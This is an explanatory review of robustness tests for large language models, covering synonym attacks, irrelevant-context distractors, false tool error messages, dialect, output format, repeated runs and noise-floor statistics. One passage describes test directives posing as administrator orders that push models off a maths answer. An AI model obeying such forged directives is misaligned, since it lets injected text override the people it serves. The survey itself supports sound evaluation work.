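# Robustness tests specific to large language models: irrelevant context, misleading error messages, output format, dialect and repeated questioning

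## What do these tests change that older robustness tests did not?

A robustness test of a language model makes a deliberate change, called a perturbation, to the input or setting of a task and measures whether the answers change when they should not. Older tests changed the wording by adding typos, swapping words for synonyms or paraphrasing whole sentences. Newer tests arrived with large language models that people use as assistants and as agents (systems that work through a job in steps and operate other software). These tests mostly leave the question alone and change what surrounds it. They add irrelevant text or old conversation before the question, include a wrong error message, demand a rigid output format or follow up with a question such as "Are you sure?" Dialect tests are also recent, though they do change the wording.

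A large language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one and adds it to the text. This step, called sampling, usually involves chance, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Anyone who runs a robustness test therefore needs to know the noise floor, the amount of apparent change that sampling alone produces.

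The prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts its answer. In a chat assistant, it includes a system message, in which the developer sets rules and a role, and a user message with the question. It usually also includes earlier turns of the conversation, since the model has no other record of them. Some models may also send a tool call, a request to outside software such as a search engine, and receive the result as text. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens, text in which they work through a problem before they answer. All of this forms one long sequence, with markers between the parts. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, treat this as a main contrast with earlier machine learning, where each task had its own type of input. For a tester, it means that stray text can enter at many points besides the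 question.

### Classical text perturbation

Most of the older tests had classifiers as their target, models that put a text under a label such as "positive review". Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built a well-known synonym attack, TextFooler. For them an altered text X_adv is a valid adversarial example of X when

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε,

where F is the classifier, Sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, and ε is a minimum that the tester sets. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to find out which ones the classifier's score depends on most. Beginning with the most influential word, it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those that belong to another part of speech or move the sentence too far in meaning, and puts in one that changes the label. If none does, it puts in the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and goes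 on to the next word. The accuracy of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that many classifiers then used as their base, fell from 90.9% to 13.6% on film reviews from the site IMDB after TextFooler had replaced about 6% of the words. That is a worst case by construction. It proves that a damaging rewording exists and leaves open how often a user would happen to type it.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed from software engineering to build CheckList, a tool that generates large numbers of small test cases of three types. Minimum functionality tests are simple sentences with known labels. Invariance tests change a detail that should not affect the label, such as the city in a complaint about an airline. Directional tests make a change that should shift the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make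 the predicted sentiment more positive. On Google's commercial sentiment service, changing the location altered the prediction in 20.8% of cases, and adding negative phrases raised the sentiment score in 34.6%.

Automatic rewording often produces faulty test examples. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran 14 attack methods on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, and had people check the output. Around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the human annotators as well, so a model that "fails" on such an example may have made no mistake. On the examples that survived the check, ELECTRA, a strong model of the day, scored an average of 41.69, against 93.16 on ordinary GLUE. Part of that gap comes from selection, since an automatic filter had kept only examples that fooled several other models.

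Once models could follow instructions, researchers could perturb the instruction instead of the data. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) divide each input into an instruction and a sample and perturb only the instruction, so one bad instruction can lower performance on every sample used with it. (They use "prompt" to mean the instruction alone, a narrower sense than is now common.) The 4,788 perturbed instructions contain typos, synonyms, irrelevant strings added at the end, and phrasings translated into English from six other languages. Word substitution lowered performance the most. The paper's introduction gives the average drop as 39%, but its results table gives 31% and 33% for the two word-level methods. The drop averaged 69% for Vicuna-13B, an open model, and 8% for GPT-4, though GPT-4 was tested only on instructions optimised against ChatGPT, because attacking it directly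 would have cost too much.

Typos and similar noise still matter. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with between 10% and 50% of the words misspelt. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell by 10.6% on one benchmark, but two small Gemma models scored higher on another than they had without the typos, and size did not predict robustness. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. With a typo in every tenth word, its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning switched on. The failures on maths problems came mainly from typos in numbers, which can change the problem itself, so some of that loss may not be a robustness failure.

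*perturber* (2026) is a software catalogue of 68 text perturbations in 11 families. It was built because each research group programs its own perturbations, even typos, and small differences between the programs make results hard to compare. This matters because a single perturbation can reverse the ranking of two models, as it did in 63% of cases in work by Romanou and colleagues that *perturber* cites.

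### When sameness is the wrong standard

Most classical tests rest on one requirement. Write x for a task, a(x) for its right answer and f(x) for the model's answer. A change T preserves the task if a(T(x)) = a(x), and for every such T the model should satisfy

f(T(x)) = f(x).

Sampling makes f(x) vary from run to run, so the practical version compares probabilities and requires P[f(T(x)) = a(x)] to equal P[f(x) = a(x)]. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes both versions. A flip, which is a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right on one question between two conditions, violates the first version even when it is an improvement. Testers therefore need accuracy figures alongside any measure of consistency.

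The requirement that f(T(x)) = f(x) also holds only for changes that preserve the task, and an assistant meets many that do not. Suppose a model requests a file through a tool call and gets an accurate message that the file does not exist. If it responds just as it would have with the file, it satisfies the requirement but fails the task. It should look elsewhere or tell the user. If the message is false, the model should check and then carry on.

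A challenge is a follow-up message that doubts the model's answer without giving new evidence. Here the right reaction depends on what the model answered first. Call that reaction r:

r = f(x) if f(x) = a(x), and r = a(x) otherwise.

A model should keep a right answer and replace a wrong one with the right one. Correcting a wrong answer is a lot to expect from a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, so a lenient tester might accept an admission of doubt instead.

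Tests like these must state the correct reaction, not just check that the answer stays the same. They also need both cases where the model should change its response and cases where it should not, because a test with only one kind cannot distinguish good judgement from a fixed habit. A model that never revises its answers gets a perfect score when only right answers are challenged, while one that always revises does well when its first answers were wrong. The same problem arises with a model that obeys every error message or ignores every one.

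Before chat assistants, CheckList's directional tests already specified how a model's output should change. Ribeiro and colleagues took both these and the invariance tests from metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that checks how a program's outputs relate to each other when its inputs change in a known way. Three years earlier, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had named the two ways a model can fail, oversensitivity (changing its answer although the meaning has stayed the same) and overstability (treating two texts alike although the meaning has changed).

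*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tests for both kinds of failure in one suite. It expands 100 school maths problems into 4,473 tests in seven families. Six families, including paraphrase, typos and irrelevant context, should leave the answer unchanged. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, for instance by removing a quantity the solution needs or adding an impossible premise, so the model should refuse or point out the fault. The four models tested, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reliably flagged missing information, but when given an impossible premise they tended to compute a number anyway. A test that only checks whether the answer stays the same might well have counted this as stability. None of the four is a current model, so the size of the problem today is unknown.

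The scoring of one of the six "same answer" families is debatable. This family appends directives that conflict with the problem, ranging from a mild suggestion to lines posing as orders from an administrator, and any departure from the original answer counts as an error. Every model fell below 80% of its own baseline accuracy somewhere along this range. The scoring seems right for a forged order. But a user who writes "ignore that" in his own message may mean it, and a model built to follow instructions is then working as intended. The correct response depends on who is entitled to give instructions, which a maths benchmark's answer key cannot determine.

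### Which of the tests are new

Of the features that seem new in these tests, the distractor, text that carries no information needed for the answer, is the oldest. Jia and Liang added distractors to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a stretch of the paragraph. In their main method, they first altered the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. They then combined the altered question with a fake answer of the right type, "Central Park", to make the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers fixed the grammar, and other crowdworkers removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. A sentence that passed this check was added to the end of the paragraph. Such a sentence is now called a hard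 negative, a distractor written to resemble the question or its answer without helping to solve it.

Sixteen published systems fell from an average F1 of 75.4 to 36.4 when tested with the most damaging of up to five added sentences for each question. F1 measures the overlap between the given answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. One of the better systems scored 80.0 on the original paragraphs, 46.9 with one of the added sentences chosen at random and 34.2 with the worst. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with the random sentence, which is good evidence that the sentences were fair. A variant that searched for the ten most damaging words, regardless of grammar, lowered the average for four systems from 75.7 to 6.7.

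Later benchmarks kept distractors as one attack among several. In PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues appended meaningless strings, such as "and true is true" repeated five times. These strings cut performance by 11% to 12% on average, far less than replacing words with synonyms did. Tests with irrelevant text are therefore new mainly in their setting. The distractor may now appear in a retrieved document or a tool result as well as in the passage, and the task may be a long calculation, whereas a 2017 system only had to mark a phrase.

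Researchers also measured dialect gaps in parsers and speech recognisers before chat assistants existed. Recent tests compare a model's answers to the same question asked in a dialect and in the standard variety, the form of a language used in schooling and most published text. The dialect version may come from native speakers or from a program that applies grammatical rules. The two answers should be equally good, but their wording may differ, and perhaps ought to.

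Testers could compare output formats only once models could write free text to order. A sentiment classifier always returns a label and a SQuAD system always returns a phrase, but a tester can ask a language model for its answer in JSON, a notation that other programs read, and compare it with an answer in plain prose. Kodavali and Singh come close to this test when they alter checkable instructions, such as by requesting four responses where the original specified two. Performance fell by 2.85%, and instruction-trained models held up better than others. Studies of input layout, by contrast, go back a few years. Golsefid cites one by Sclar and colleagues (2024) in which format changes that kept the meaning moved accuracy by as much as 76 points on a single task.

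Tests that use misleading error messages or challenge a model's answer have no real precedent in the testing of text classifiers, which call no tools and have no second turn. The error-message test most resembles fault injection, in which engineers deliberately make part of a system fail to see how the rest responds. Tests can also tamper with a model's written reasoning, which older models did not produce. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gives 13 models a partial solution, either correct or corrupted, and compares how often they go on to reach the right answer, using 100 problems for each type of corruption.

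| Test | What changes | Right reaction | Ancestor | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | A distractor joins the prompt | Same answer | Adversarial SQuAD (Jia and Liang) | More places for the distractor to sit; longer reasoning tasks |
| Earlier conversation | Turns on another matter come before the question | Same answer as in a fresh conversation | Changes to the order or choice of worked examples in a prompt | Needs a model that holds a conversation |
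| Error message | A tool result reports a failure, truly or falsely, or is wrong with no error message at all (a silent failure) | Act on a true report; check a false one and carry on; catch a silent failure | Fault injection in software | Needs a model that uses tools |
| Output format | The answer must fit a fixed structure | Same content in the required form | Changes to input layout | The demand falls on the output; constrained decoding can block every token that breaks the format |
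| Dialect | The question moves from the standard variety to a dialect | Equal quality | Dialect gaps in parsers and speech recognisers | Covers open questions and whole benchmarks |
| Challenge | A follow-up doubts the answer and offers no evidence | Keep a right answer, correct a wrong one | None among text classifiers | Needs a second turn |

### How surveys sort the tests

Surveys divide the field differently. *Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs* (Ye, Ou and colleagues, 2023), an early example, separated robustness (faulty or hostile input) from consistency (the same meaning in other words) and added credibility (whether a model had memorised the test data). ChatGPT's accuracy changed by 3.2% on average between inputs with the same meaning. Credibility matters most for the newer tests, because a model that recalls the answer will appear unaffected by any distractor. On some datasets, ChatGPT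 still gave the correct answer after the testers had completely corrupted the passage that contained it.

Zhang and colleagues classify robustness by the source of the problem: adversarial robustness concerns manipulated prompts, and out-of-distribution robustness concerns situations unlike the training data. Evaluation is a third branch. Their formal definition adds up the model's loss on the original input, its loss on the perturbed input and the distance between the two outputs. It also includes, as "reliability", the case where the perturbation changes the right answer. A true error message belongs in this category. But in their formula for adversarial prompts, they again assume that the right answer stays the same.

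*Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists seven dimensions, and the newer tests don't fall under any single one. The survey discusses distracting text both as a form of attack and in explaining why noisy input does harm. Dialect could go under unfamiliar style or under fairness. No dimension is named for tool results or for challenges to an answer. The survey does warn that rigidly enforcing consistency could make a model less able to adapt to new inputs, a problem related to Jia and Liang's overstability.

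Golsefid's arrangement is the most useful of these for the tests in the table, because it gives each family of perturbations an expected behaviour before anyone runs a model. But it covers only single questions, so it does not yet include challenges to an answer or failed tool calls.

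## How is a real effect told apart from chance?

The simplest robustness test is to ask a model the same question, in the same words, in two separate conversations and compare the answers. The conversations are separate because repeating the question within one could come across as a challenge to the first answer. Any difference between the answers is part of the noise floor, the variation that occurs even when the prompt doesn't change.

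### Why the same question gets different answers

Sampling is one reason. The token probabilities come from scores that the model computes, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the probabilities favour high scores. The chance of token i with score yᵢ is

P(i) = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T).

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the first scores higher by 1. The software picks the first token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

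*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same task because users can't set the model's temperature. In each run, about 96% of the test cases it wrote were valid, but for 10 of the 43 requirements, the number of valid cases changed between runs.

Greedy decoding often produces different text on repeated runs of the same prompt, although in theory the text should be identical. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's code still varied at temperature zero, and described the reason as controversial. Part of the reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes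 out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

A model's scores come from an enormous number of such sums. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide which is chosen, and everything after that token may differ too. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

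Yuan and colleagues say the order of the additions changes between runs because parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU) don't always run in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rejects that explanation. In the routines that run a language model, the order in which threads finish normally doesn't affect a sum, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same results. But a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums, so an answer can change with the number of other people using the service at that moment.

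According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical when the model used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These routines are slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, they took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the usual ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the model-serving program SGLang has adopted the same remedy. A tester who reaches a model through a company's service cannot control the batches.

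Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding can affect accuracy by running four small open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on the mathematics competition AIME'24 had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 9.15 points in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. A model of similar size that doesn't generate reasoning tokens had a standard deviation of 1.71 points in BF16, probably because a short answer contains fewer near-ties. Scores on AIME'24 also vary more because it has only 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

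### How much scores move between identical runs

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic measurement of how much results vary between identical runs. The team ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. On some tasks the best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 5% to 15%. The team also counted how often all ten runs produced the same text and how often they gave the same final answer. On a logic task, GPT-4o gave the same answer in every run for 99.6% of questions but the same text for only 36.8%. On college mathematics it gave the same answer in every run for half the questions and the same text for none. Agreement tended to be lower for longer responses. When the team ran one of the Llama models on their own machines without the usual speed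 optimisations, the results were identical every time, which fits the batching explanation.

More recent figures for variation between runs differ widely. In *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a family of Arabic models, almost 90% of benchmark results moved by less than a point over three runs, but on one test of 100 questions the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models operate particle-physics software, ran each of ten model set-ups five times. The standard deviation averaged 0.0126 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was small next to the improvement when models could use a structured interface instead of the software's own syntax. The paper therefore accepts that improvement as real, but it doesn't accept rankings between set-ups that differ by only one or two passed tasks. This seems the right way to use the standard deviation.

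Scores on agent tasks and in programming contests can vary much more between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-using tasks, 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), MiniMax-M2 had contest ratings of 1832, 1503 and 1483 in its first three runs on identical problems, while Kimi K2's ratings stayed within 30 points.

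Much of the difference between benchmarks comes from their size. If pᵢ is the model's chance of a right answer on question i and there are N questions, the standard deviation of the score in a single run is

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N.

If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error of its score is 7.3 points on a test of 30 questions, 4 points on 100 and less than 0.4 on 12,000. Evaluators already allow for this by running small tests more times. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that in autumn 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran AIME25, which has 30 problems, ten times and MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions, once.

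A model's score is uncertain partly because its answers vary from run to run and partly because another set of problems might have been easier or harder. Repeating the test reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, 2026) examined this limit with 16 models, 99 coding problems and five runs for each of two prompts. On these problems, repetition could narrow a confidence interval by at most 23%, and 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard remained statistically indistinguishable. Repeated runs help more in a robustness test, because it compares a model with itself on the same questions and their difficulty largely cancels out. This advantage applies only to claims about those questions, and claims about questions in general still require testing more of them.

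### Flips without any perturbation

Take one question that a model answers correctly 80% of the time. Two runs disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, or the other way round, so the chance of disagreement is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Nearly a third of such pairs contain a flip even though nothing has changed. If the model has a chance p of answering correctly each time, the flip rate is 2p(1 − p). This rate is highest at p = 50%, where half of all pairs disagree, and falls to 9.5% at p = 95%.

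A tester who knows only that a model scores 80% on a benchmark can't predict how often identical runs will disagree. The model may have an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, or it may always get the same 80 questions in 100 right and miss the other 20, in which case identical runs never disagree. The tester can distinguish these cases only by asking each question several times.

This affects even a simple comparison. Suppose a model answers 100 questions once without a perturbation and once with it, and gets 80 right each time, but ten answers change from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. If the model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, sampling alone would produce about 32 such changes, so these 20 are no evidence of harm. But if the model had always given the same 100 answers across many unperturbed runs, the perturbation almost certainly caused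 all 20.

### Measures and what they miss

Accuracy is A₀ without the perturbation and A₁ with it. The model's chance of answering question i correctly is pᵢ without the perturbation and qᵢ with it, and the difference is Δᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ. The number of answers that flip from right to wrong is b, and the number that flip from wrong to right is c. The table applies the common measures to the 100 questions above, estimating each pᵢ and qᵢ from a single answer as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

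| Measure | Formula | Result with ten flips each way |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy change | A₁ − A₀ = (c − b) / N | 0 |
| Relative drop | (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ | 0 |
| Flip rate | (b + c) / N | 20% |
| Instability (INS) | Average of Δᵢ with its sign ignored | 20% |
| Worst-tail degradation (WTD) | Average loss among the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ | 100% |

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, introduced INS and WTD for an experiment that put meaningless pseudo-words in front of questions. In full,

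INS = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ| and WTD = −(1/m) Σ Δᵢ,

where the second sum covers only the m questions with the lowest Δᵢ and m is 10% of N, rounded up. Accuracy change misses every loss that a gain elsewhere offsets. INS counts gains and losses alike, and WTD looks only at the worst losses. The example also shows how badly they mislead when a tester asks each question once: a WTD of 100% sounds disastrous, yet it could be pure chance.

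*When LLMs get significantly worse* builds on a standard test for a net loss, which is based on b and c. If the perturbation has no effect, a flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A split at least as uneven as fifteen losses and five gains would then occur about 4% of the time. Ten losses and ten gains is exactly the split expected by chance, so the test can't detect harm that is offset by equal gains.

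Treating repeated runs as independent observations can make a chance difference look like a real effect. Suppose a model always gives the same answers, and a test changes six of them from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. That is weak evidence of a real effect. Running the test a hundred times and adding up the changes gives 600 against 400, which looks like overwhelming evidence even though every run repeats the first. Averaging the runs for each question, then treating each question as one independent observation, avoids this mistake.

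Some uses depend on a model succeeding every time. The measure for this is pass^k, the chance of success in all of k runs, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, credit to Yao and colleagues (2024):

pass^k = (1/N) Σ pᵢᵏ.

A model with an 80% chance of success on every task has a pass^5, the chance that all five runs succeed, of 0.8⁵, or 33%. A model that always succeeds on 80 tasks in 100 and always fails on the rest has the same average accuracy but a pass^5 of 80%. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which for the first model is 99.97% at k = 5. Rabanser and colleagues use a related score for agents, the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The score for a task is 1 whether the agent always completes it or always fails it, so it doesn't measure how good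 the agent is.

### Cohen's h, for changes that may also help

Relative drop suits attacks because they are meant to lower accuracy. Ordinary variation, such as a missing question mark or a sentence in capitals, can just as easily turn a wrong answer into a right one. For such variation, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out two problems with computing the drop question by question. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, but the opposite rise counts as a gain of 700%. If the original answer was wrong, the formula divides by zero, so testers leave out the questions on which the model could only improve.

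They use instead Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√q) − 2 arcsin(√p).

Dividing h by π puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. The fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives −0.5 and the rise gives +0.5. The arcsine also stretches the ends of the scale, where proportions vary less by chance, so a five-point rise has an h of 0.10 when it starts at 50% and 0.29 when it starts at 94%. By a common rule of thumb, an h of 0.2 (about 0.06 after dividing by π) is a small effect.

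Ackerman and colleagues tested seven open models with typos, changes of case and spacing, paraphrases and, for one dataset, an unrelated passage next to the relevant one. The average signed effect was negligible in all but one combination of model and dataset. When the signs were ignored, most averages reached the "small" range. For Llama 3 (70B) on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the signed average was −0.04 and the unsigned average was 0.15. The signed average is closer to zero because gains and losses offset each other.

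It is harder to say how much of that 0.15 is real. The study marks unsigned effects as significant when their confidence interval excludes zero, but an average of unsigned numbers is above zero whenever any result changes, even by chance. An unsigned effect needs to exceed the average change that randomness alone would produce. Greedy decoding removed most of that randomness, though not necessarily all of it, as Atil and colleagues found.

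### Estimating the noise floor

Zhang and colleagues estimate the floor with a bootstrap, a method that makes artificial experiments by drawing repeatedly from data already collected. It works like this:

1. Ask every question many times without the perturbation and record each answer as right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 times at a temperature of 1.
2. For each question, draw 20 results at random from those 20, putting each one back before the next draw. These form an artificial baseline.
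3. Draw from the same 20 results again to stand in for the perturbed runs. The real experiment had ten pseudo-word texts with two runs each, so the artificial one has ten groups of two.
4. Compute INS and WTD from the artificial data with the usual formulas.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times. The average INS and the average WTD are the two noise floors.
6. Subtract each floor from the value observed in the real experiment.

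Both artificial conditions come from the same unperturbed answers, so any difference between them is due to chance. This difference can be large. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, the success rates of two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 10 percentage points on average, even when nothing has changed.

In the real data, GPT-5.4 had an observed INS of 6.7% on MMLU-Pro and a floor of 2.1%, which leaves 4.6%. The open model gpt-oss-120b had an observed INS of 6.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but its floor was 5.3%, so most of its apparent instability came from sampling.

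Subtraction is only a rough correction, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it gives an unbiased estimate. Noise inflates the average size of a change mainly where the true change is near zero. Where a perturbation lowers the score by 50 points, random errors above and below that figure mostly cancel, so subtracting the full floor removes too much. A smaller error makes the correction remove too little, because a question answered correctly 20 times out of 20 adds nothing to the floor, though the model might well miss it one time in fifty.

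### Why the worst questions look worse than they are

WTD has an additional problem, because the tester picks the worst 10% of questions using the same noisy results that then measure the damage. Some of those questions are there only because the model was lucky in the baseline runs and unlucky in the perturbed ones, and they would look better on a second try. If every question had an 80% chance of success and the perturbation did nothing, the worst tenth would still show an average loss of roughly 22 percentage points with 20 baseline and 20 perturbed runs per question.

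Zhang and colleagues' cleaner remedy is to split the baseline runs and the perturbed runs for each question into halves, use one half to choose the worst 10%, and measure the loss only on the other half, so that luck in the first half doesn't carry over. They then swap the halves and average over 200 random splits. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the uncorrected WTD was 36.8%. Subtracting the floor reduces it to 26.2%, and splitting gives 29.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.9% to 38.1%. A large loss therefore remains after either correction, but its size is quite uncertain even with 500 questions and 40 runs of each.

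The same halves can also show whether the questions that moved in one half moved in the other. If the movement were pure noise, the correlation between the halves would be near zero. It was 0.73 for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, where the noise floor was nearly as high as the observed instability.

### Effects that come from the scoring

None of these corrections help if the scoring is faulty. For example, a program might look for "Answer: 42", but after a perturbation the model ends with "so the total comes to forty-two". The program will mark this right answer wrong on every run, so the flip will be repeatable even though it has nothing to do with whether the model can solve the problem.

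Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording arises this way. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates and scored the results in two ways. The traditional method either extracts the answer with fixed rules or, for multiple choice, compares the probabilities the model gives to the options without reading its written answer. The other method used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, giving it the question, the reference answer and the response to decide whether the response matched the reference answer in meaning.

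On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with the traditional method. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point with the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge, which can't be right, since twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.) The judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. A judge isn't always necessary. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program recognises equivalent expressions, scores were about equally stable with rules and with the judge.

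That is strong evidence against rigid scoring, but weaker evidence for the larger conclusion that sensitivity is mostly an artefact. Even with the judge, the ranking correlation for the same four models reached only 0.50 on GPQA. Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. All 12 answers got the same verdict on only 73% of the questions, and on only 52% of those from GPQA. The team presents these as high rates of agreement, but on about a quarter of the questions, and nearly half of those from GPQA, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. A standard deviation of overall accuracy can't show this, because flips in opposite directions cancel. The study includes no repeated runs of an identical prompt, so it's unclear how many of these flips the templates caused.

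Zhang and colleagues' pseudo-word experiment, which used a different perturbation, supports the same conclusion. A model graded every answer, so rigid matching can't explain the flips they found, and many of those flips exceeded the noise floor. Scoring therefore seems to account for much of the change in overall accuracy and rankings that older studies reported, but less of the change on single questions.

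Using a model as a judge adds noise. In LiveMCPBench, the judge writes a new list of key points for a task each time it grades, so the criteria may differ between runs, and this accounts for part of the 19-point spread. When Hua and colleagues compared two judges on ARC-Challenge, most results barely changed, but the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.5 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 2.0 points when Gemini graded its own answers.

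A judge also can't make up for a flawed test whose versions ask for different things. For a robustness task in *ELOQUENT 2024*, Sahlgren, Karlgren and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo rate how similar a model's replies to related prompts were, and said they didn't claim the ratings were reliable. The lowest-scoring set of prompts asked for advice after an encounter with a colleague, with the user mentioning PTSD in one version and ADHD in another. All five models scored 1 out of 5 because their advice differed between versions, although a sensible adviser would also have given different advice.

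## Does irrelevant text in the prompt lower accuracy?

Irrelevant text lowers accuracy when it resembles the question. On some tasks, such text, known as hard negatives, cut the scores of strong reasoning models by more than half. Unrelated text lowers average accuracy less. In one large study from 2026, it had very little effect on average accuracy, though it still changed the answers to particular questions.

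### A single added sentence

The current form of the test began with school maths. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of word problems, and added one irrelevant sentence at a time. In one of them, Jessica is six years older than Claire, and Claire will be 20 in two years. Twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. How old is Jessica now? The answer is 24 with or without the father. (Anyone who works out his age will find that he was 14 when Claire was born, which is odd but makes no difference.)

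The team generated these sentences from templates, varying whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. They checked by hand that the sentences didn't change the answer. The full set, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems, but they tested only 4,000 of them to save money.

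The main model tested was Codex, an early OpenAI model. With a prompt that showed one problem solved step by step, its accuracy was 95.0% on the original problems and 72.4% with a distractor. On-topic distractors lowered accuracy more than off-topic ones (63.1% against 80.7%). A sentence about a character's relative or neighbour also lowered it more than one about a stranger (68.3% against 76.6%), while the size of the number in the distractor mattered less.

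Some wrong answers used the irrelevant number, but others did not. One problem asks for the cost of a year's supply of soap when a bar costs $8 and lasts two months, and adds that a neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. The correct answer is $48. With one style of prompt, Codex priced the soap at $8 × 10 and answered $960. With another, it did not use the ten but left out the fact that a bar lasts two months, and answered $96.

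The fall of 22.6 points probably overstates the harm, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. The same step-by-step prompt solved only about 60% of GSM8K problems in general, so some of the 95% on the chosen problems may reflect luck with a particular wording, and almost any change to the text would have lost part of it. The comparison between on-topic and off-topic sentences doesn't have this weakness, since it used the same 100 problems for both.

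A stricter measure in the study counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every version right. Codex solved 6% of problems this way with the step-by-step prompt and 18% with a prompt that first split the problem into smaller ones. Adding a distractor to the worked example in the second prompt raised the 18% to 28%. Each problem had about 40 versions, though, and a model that got 95% of versions right, with errors at random, would pass all 40 on only 13% of problems (0.95⁴⁰).

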